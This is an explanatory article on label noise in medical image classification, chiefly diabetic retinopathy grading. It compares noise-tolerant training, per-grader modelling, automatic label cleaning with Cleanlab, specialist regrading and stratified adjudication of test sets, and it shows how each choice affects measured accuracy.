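Researchers whose photographs have only one grade each can train a classifier with a method that tolerates wrong labels, correct the labels automatically, or pay specialists to regrade some of the photographs. Any of these can produce a better classifier, but to make its score more accurate, the researchers have to correct the test labels without favouring the classifier.

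### Why wrong labels do less harm in training

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed each training label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They trained a small network on 50,000 of these images and tested it on 10,000 with correct labels. The last column below shows what the network would have scored if the test labels had been as noisy as the training labels.

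| Wrong training labels | Error on correct test labels | Accuracy on correct test labels | Accuracy on equally bad test labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.01% | 98.99% | 98.99% |
| 50% | 2.29% | 97.71% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 8.23% | 91.77% | 19.1% |

In the last row, the network classifies 91.77% of the digits correctly, but only a fifth of those still have the correct label. When the network is wrong, it matches the label only if the label shows the same wrong digit, which has a probability of 0.8/9. Its measured accuracy is therefore 0.9177 × 0.2 + 0.0823 × 0.8/9, or 19.1%. A perfect classifier would score 20%, and the network trained on correct labels would score 19.9%, so a true difference of seven points between the two networks shrinks to less than one point.

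The network can learn from these labels, 80% of which are wrong, because the errors are spread evenly across the other nine digits. Of 1,000 sevens, about 200 keep the label 7 and about 89 get each of the other labels, so 7 is still the most common label. If 90% of the labels were wrong, all ten labels would be equally common for every digit, and the network could learn nothing from them.

Guan and colleagues also estimated how many bad labels are worth one good one. They used mutual information, which measures how much a label reveals about the true digit. If a share n of the labels is wrong, it equals

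ln 10 + (1 − n) ln(1 − n) + n ln(n/9).

A correct label gives 2.3, and a label that is wrong 80% of the time gives 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 of the noisy labels are equivalent to about 1,148 correct ones, and in practice the network needed about 1,000 correct labels to do as well. When half the labels are wrong, the formula equates one correct label with only four or five noisy ones. A larger training set can therefore make up for random errors, but enlarging a test set that contains them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

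None of this holds for systematic errors. If a labeller marked most of the sevens as ones, the network would learn to classify sevens as ones.

### Learning what each doctor would say

Doctors' errors are not distributed that way, so Guan and colleagues tried a different approach for diabetic retinopathy. They had 126,522 training photographs, most of them from Google's 2016 study. Different graders agreed only 55.4% of the time, and graders who saw a photograph a second time gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

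The usual method trains a network on the average of the grades each photograph received. Guan and colleagues instead gave their network 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others together. Each output was trained only on the photographs its doctor or group had graded. For a new photograph, the network averages the 31 predicted grades. A further version also learned how much weight to give each output, based on how well that output's predicted grades helped to match the grades other doctors had given.

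Three retina specialists adjudicated the 3,547 test photographs. The researchers had removed the grades of everyone who worked on the test set from the training data, so the network couldn't learn those people's habits. The table also gives results for the 7,804 validation photographs, which had unadjudicated grades and which the researchers used to choose settings.

| Training method | Five-grade error, adjudicated | Five-grade error, unadjudicated | Specificity at 97% sensitivity, adjudicated | Specificity at 97% sensitivity, unadjudicated |
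|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% | 9.71% | 79.60% | 94.60% |
| Each doctor modelled, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.41% | 81.81% | 93.13% |
| Each doctor modelled, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.35% | 82.69% | 93.53% |

Modelling the doctors reduced error by more than three points and raised specificity for referable DR (moderate or worse) when measured against adjudicated grades. Against ordinary grades, it reduced error by only a tenth as much and lowered specificity by a point. A team with only the ordinary grades might have dropped the method. The labels may not fully explain the difference in results, because the two sets contain different photographs and about half of those with adjudicated grades come from Messidor-2.

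The much simpler step of training the network to predict all five grades, instead of only referable or not, raised its AUC for referable DR from 0.956 to 0.971. Modelling the doctors added only another 0.003. Anyone with a single-graded dataset can keep the five grades during training without any extra labelling. Modelling the doctors requires a record of who graded what, which Kaggle never released, and can't help with a dataset like BRSET, where one person graded everything.

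### Ten methods, tested on health workers' mistakes

Many researchers have proposed training methods for noisy labels that don't need to know who the graders were. In December 2025, Ma and colleagues published LNMBench, which compares ten of them with ordinary training on seven medical datasets. The methods fall into four families:

- T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate how often labellers mistake each class for each other class, and correct for it.
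- SCE and CDR change the training rule so that the network is slower to memorise labels that don't fit the general pattern.
- Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR train two networks together and select the images whose labels look most trustworthy.
- DISC and DivideMix also look for suspect labels, but keep the images and replace the labels with the network's own predictions.

DRTiD is the most informative dataset for this purpose because its training and test labels come from different people. Community health workers labeled 1,600 training and 400 validation photographs, and experts labeled 1,100 test photographs by consensus. The table shows accuracy on the five grades, averaged over three runs. In the first column of results, training stopped when the network best matched the health workers' grades on the validation photographs. The second column shows the average accuracy over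 the last five rounds of training.

| Method | Stopped early | End of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| SCE | 55.1% | 56.0% |
| CDR | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| VolMinNet | 47.7% | 47.5% |
| DivideMix | 52.7% | 41.1% |
| DISC | 44.3% | 45.2% |
| Co-teaching | 36.9% | 38.3% |

Ordinary training lost 13 points between the two columns, probably because the network memorised the health workers' mistakes. By the end of training, four of the ten methods (SCE, CDR, VolMinNet and Co-teaching+) had overtaken it, although the paper's text reports this only for SCE. With early stopping, none of the ten beat ordinary training. Early stopping requires no special method, and here the noisy validation labels were good enough to show when to stop.

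The results on Kaggle DR+, the regraded part of the Kaggle collection, support the same conclusion. With early stopping, no method beat ordinary training by more than 0.3 points.

DISC did so badly because it learned to recognise healthy eyes but misclassified nearly everything else. Ma and colleagues trace this kind of failure to how such methods select labels. Early in training, a network predicts common classes well and rare ones badly. A correct label on a rare class then disagrees with the network's prediction as much as a wrong label on a common one, so the method rejects both. On a set of skin images with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image from two of the rarer classes and never learned to recognise them.

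The same could easily happen with DR. In the Kaggle training set, severe and proliferative disease together make up 1,581 of 35,126 photographs, or 4.5%. A method set to reject the most surprising 20% of labels could discard all 1,581, and they would make up less than a quarter of the labels it rejected.

Ma and colleagues adapted DISC by setting a separate threshold for each class and making two changes to the training rule. This raised its accuracy on DRTiD to 58.2% with early stopping, still slightly below ordinary training. At the end of training its accuracy was 57.2%, the best end-of-training result. DRTiD is a small dataset, and LNMBench leaves out methods designed for medical images because their code wasn't public. These results give little reason to expect much from the well-known methods, though a better one may exist.

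### Random noise is a poor model of a grader

Developers often test such methods by randomly corrupting correct labels, and the methods look much better in those tests. DivideMix was one of the two most accurate methods in LNMBench's tests with random errors, but by the end of training it did worse than ordinary training on both retinal datasets. SCE and CDR did best on labels with real errors.

Randomly changing labels produces mistakes that no grader would make. If 20% of labels on a five-step scale are changed at random, each healthy eye has a 5% chance of being labelled "severe" and a 5% chance of being labelled "proliferative". In Google's adjudication study, this would put about 148 of the 1,478 healthy photographs in those two grades. The specialists' majority vote put none of the 1,478 in either grade.

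Human errors are also more common on photographs that are hard to read. If an obviously healthy eye is labelled "severe" at random, the network can still learn the right label from thousands of similar photographs that are labelled correctly. But a grader who tends to overlook a single faint haemorrhage will label most photographs of this kind "healthy", so the network sees few correct examples and learns to make the same mistake.

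Ma and colleagues measured part of this effect on images of bowel tissue. They trained one network to find which wrong class each image most resembled, then used its predictions to choose the wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, ordinary training with early stopping reached 76% accuracy with these plausible errors and 93% with random ones. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the difference was too small to matter. The plausible errors came from a network, however, which may confuse different images than a pathologist would.

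### How a program finds suspect labels

Automatic cleaning changes the labels themselves. Cleanlab, a widely used open-source program, relies on a method called confident learning. *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, a study of heart rhythm recordings, describes its central step, which compares each predicted probability with the average for its class. For retinal photographs, the procedure would run as follows:

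1. Train a classifier on part of the dataset and have it predict the grades of the rest. Rotate the parts until every photograph has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each grade, take all the photographs labelled with it and average the probability that the classifier gave to that grade. This average becomes the grade's threshold.
3. Flag a photograph if its probability for a different grade reaches that grade's threshold.
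4. Delete or relabel the flagged photographs, then train again and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the classifier gives photographs labelled healthy an average probability of 0.90 for "healthy", and those labelled moderate an average of 0.60 for "moderate". A photograph labelled healthy is flagged if the classifier gives "moderate" a probability of 0.65, because that is above the 0.60 average. A photograph labelled moderate is not flagged if the classifier gives "healthy" 0.65, because that is well below the 0.90 average.

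Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and safety of automated label cleaning on multimodal retinal images*, tested Cleanlab on fundus photographs and optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They planted errors in up to 70% of the labels and ran six rounds of cleaning. Depending on the dataset and the amount of noise, Cleanlab corrected 86.6% to 97.5% of the wrong labels, missed 0.5% to 2.8% and misclassified 0.4% to 10.6%. Training RETFound, a network for retinal images, on the cleaned labels raised its accuracy by 0.3% to 52.9%.

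The benefit was much smaller on EyePACS and APTOS 2019, where label accuracy rose by 1.3% and 1.8%. Those datasets may have had fewer errors to find, or their errors may have been harder to detect than planted ones. A program can easily spot a healthy eye labelled "proliferative", but not an eye that was labelled "mild" because the grader mistook its only haemorrhage for a microaneurysm.

The percentages for corrected, missed and misclassified labels cover only labels that were originally wrong, so they leave out correct labels that the program changed. Lin and colleagues call this danger over-cleaning, and they developed a dataset quality score to help decide when to stop cleaning.

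*Study on image data cleaning method of early esophageal cancer* illustrates how automatic cleaning could add more label errors than it removes. The researchers took 3,216 images from esophageal examinations, assumed that all the labels were correct, and reversed 100 of them. Their cleaning program flagged 206 images, including 93 of the 100 planted errors and 113 images whose labels were assumed to be correct. They argued that deleting all 206 would do no harm because they made up only 6.4% of the images, which is probably true for training. But if the original labels were correct, reversing the flagged labels instead would have left 120 errors, made up of 113 new ones and the 7 that the program missed.

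Automatic cleaning is riskiest when most labels are already right. In the earlier example of one grader and 10,000 photographs, 359 referral labels were wrong. A program that corrected 90% of them would still add more errors than it removed if it also changed 3.4% of the correct labels.

Another weakness of Cleanlab is that its classifier learns from the wrong labels before the program has corrected any. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* describes how to avoid this by training the cleaning models only on cases where two imperfect sources agree. In a simulation on breast tumour data with a 15% error rate for each source, this reduced label contamination from 27.8% to 3.0%. But the simulation assumed that the two sources err independently. A grader and a classifier that both overlook faint lesions will agree on many wrong labels, which the cleaning models would then learn from.

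### A test set cleaned by a relative of the classifier

Some researchers also clean their test labels this way. *Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis* used Cleanlab to correct the training, validation and test labels, so that the final score would rest on better labels chosen by a consistent rule. But Cleanlab used predictions from an EfficientNetB5 network, apparently an early version of the classifier the study went on to test.

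Suppose that 1,000 test labels are all correct and a cleaning model misclassifies 60 of the images. For 30 of these, the model's confidence is high enough that the program replaces the correct label with the model's answer. One classifier being tested has the same design and training data as the cleaning model and makes the same 60 mistakes. Another also makes 60 mistakes, but on different images.

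| Classifier | True accuracy | Accuracy on the cleaned labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makes the cleaning model's mistakes | 94% | 97% |
| Makes different mistakes | 94% | 91% |

Cleaning has created a six-point gap between two equally good classifiers. In a real test set, cleaning would also remove some of the grader's errors, so both scores might be closer to the truth. But nobody could tell from the scores how much of a classifier's lead came from resembling the cleaning model.

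*Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Counterfactual Explanations*, a study of posture, used Cleanlab only to flag suspect test labels. Two experts then reassessed those people without seeing the original labels, and when they disagreed, a third expert joined them and the majority decided. This prevents Cleanlab from overwriting a correct label by itself. The researchers reported scores on both the original and the corrected labels. The corrections can still favour classifiers similar to the one Cleanlab relied on, because the experts would not review a wrong label if that classifier had made the same mistake.

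### Regrading by specialists

Adjudication is hard to organise because three retina specialists have to join the same discussion. Ali and colleagues tested a system that lets specialists work from different places and at different times. A photograph on which they disagree passes from one specialist to the next until they agree on a grade. Five panels graded the same 499 photographs, four of them remotely. Two of the remote panels recorded only the severity grade, while the other two also followed a rubric based on visible features in the photograph.

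The rubric didn't consistently improve agreement with the panel that met in person. The weighted kappas were 0.921 and 0.963 with it, and 0.948 and 0.943 without. But the panels that used the rubric needed fewer rounds to resolve a dispute, probably because it shows the specialists what they disagree about. If one has recorded a haemorrhage and another has not, they know where to look.

Remote work makes adjudication easier to organise, but every photograph still needs three readings. For the DRStageNet2 classifier, researchers therefore had one specialist regrade only selected training photographs, which changed 2,592 labels. Behar describes three rounds of regrading. In the first, the specialist reviewed photographs that the classifier had placed at least two grades away from the label, since these were likely to include the worst errors. The next two rounds covered differences of about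 one grade. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round without changing its design.

They trained on five of the six public collections and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each had been the test set. Mean accuracy on the five grades rose by 3.6%, and weighted kappa rose from 0.89 to 0.91. If all of that is real improvement, it is a large gain for 3,984 readings by one person.

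But part of the improvement may come from the test labels. Every collection was used for training in some runs and for testing in another, so a photograph regraded for training was also a test photograph. If the researchers tested on the new labels, changing 2.8% of them to match the classifier's answers could have raised its measured accuracy by up to 2.8 points without improving the classifier. Scoring the first and last versions of the classifier on the original labels, and then on labels that an independent panel had adjudicated, would separate real improvement from the effect of the changed labels.

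### What each option costs and corrects

| Option | Main cost | What it can correct | Suitable for test labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or noise-tolerant training | Computing time | Nothing in the labels, but the classifier copies fewer random errors | No |
| Modelling each doctor | Computing time and a record of who graded what | The influence of unreliable graders | No |
| Automatic cleaning | Computing time | Mostly glaring errors, while damaging some correct labels | No |
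| A specialist regrades photographs the classifier got wrong | One reading each | Errors that the classifier doesn't share | Not by itself |
| A panel adjudicates a random sample | Three readings each, plus discussion | The estimate of the classifier's score | Yes |
| A panel adjudicates the whole test set | The same for every photograph | Most errors visible in the photographs | Yes, the best choice if affordable |

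The cheap options are worth trying on training data, because a team can use a clean test set to measure whether they helped. Guan and colleagues' different results for adjudicated and ordinary grades suggest that a team can't choose between the options without such a test set. A team short of money should therefore spend it on the test labels before the training labels.

### Spending a fixed budget on the test set

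Suppose a team has 10,000 test photographs with one grade each and can have a panel adjudicate only 1,000 of them. The grader and classifier are the same as in the earlier example. The classifier's true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 95%, but they measure 84.3% and 92.2% when the grader's labels are used as the reference.

A simple random sample of 1,000 photographs would give an unbiased estimate, but only about 116 of them would be referable, so the margin of error for sensitivity would be about ±5 percentage points. Regrading only the photographs on which the classifier and the original grader disagreed, as Wang and colleagues did for their published correction, would use 851 of the 1,000 regrades. It would still count the classifier as correct whenever both had missed a referable case.

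A better plan divides the photographs into four groups, according to the grader's label and the classifier's answer, and draws a random sample from each. The team then scales the panel's findings up to the size of the group. The panel's results might look like this:

| Grader's label | Classifier's answer | Photographs | Adjudicated | Judged referable | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
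| Referable | Referable | 780 | 50 | 50 | 780 |
| Referable | Non-referable | 145 | 145 | 86 | 86 |
| Non-referable | Referable | 706 | 105 | 40 | 269 |
| Non-referable | Non-referable | 8,369 | 700 | 3 | 36 |

An estimated 1,171 photographs are referable, and the classifier flagged 1,049 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 89.6%, with a margin of roughly three points, which is close to the true 90%. Its estimated specificity is 95%.

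Most of the budget goes to the last group, although the panel will find very few referable photographs there. Each one it finds represents 12 in the whole group, all missed by the classifier. If the classifier and the grader overlook the same faint lesions, only regrading this group can reveal it. In the extreme case where the grader also missed all 116 referable photographs that the classifier missed, the panel would find about ten of them in a sample of 700. Rechecking only the disagreements would find none and would give the classifier a sensitivity of 100%.

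Hiring three specialists to adjudicate 1,000 photographs is better than hiring one to read 3,000. The larger sample would narrow the margin of error, but the labels would again depend on one reader, and two of Google's three specialists missed about a quarter of referable cases when they read alone. The panel's advantage depends on its members seeing the photographs in random order, so that the grouping doesn't reveal the old label or the classifier's answer.

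The team can also score other classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs, because it knows how likely each photograph was to enter the sample and can weight it accordingly. The margins of error will be wider for a classifier whose answers differ greatly from those used to form the groups, so a team that already has several classifiers to compare should form the groups from all their answers. If it also needs adjudicated grades to choose a threshold, it should set some photographs aside for that and leave them out of the final score.

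The team should publish the sampling weights, the original labels, each specialist's first grade and the panel's decision. Other researchers could then calculate a classifier's score against any one of the three specialists, which they can't do with Google's published results.
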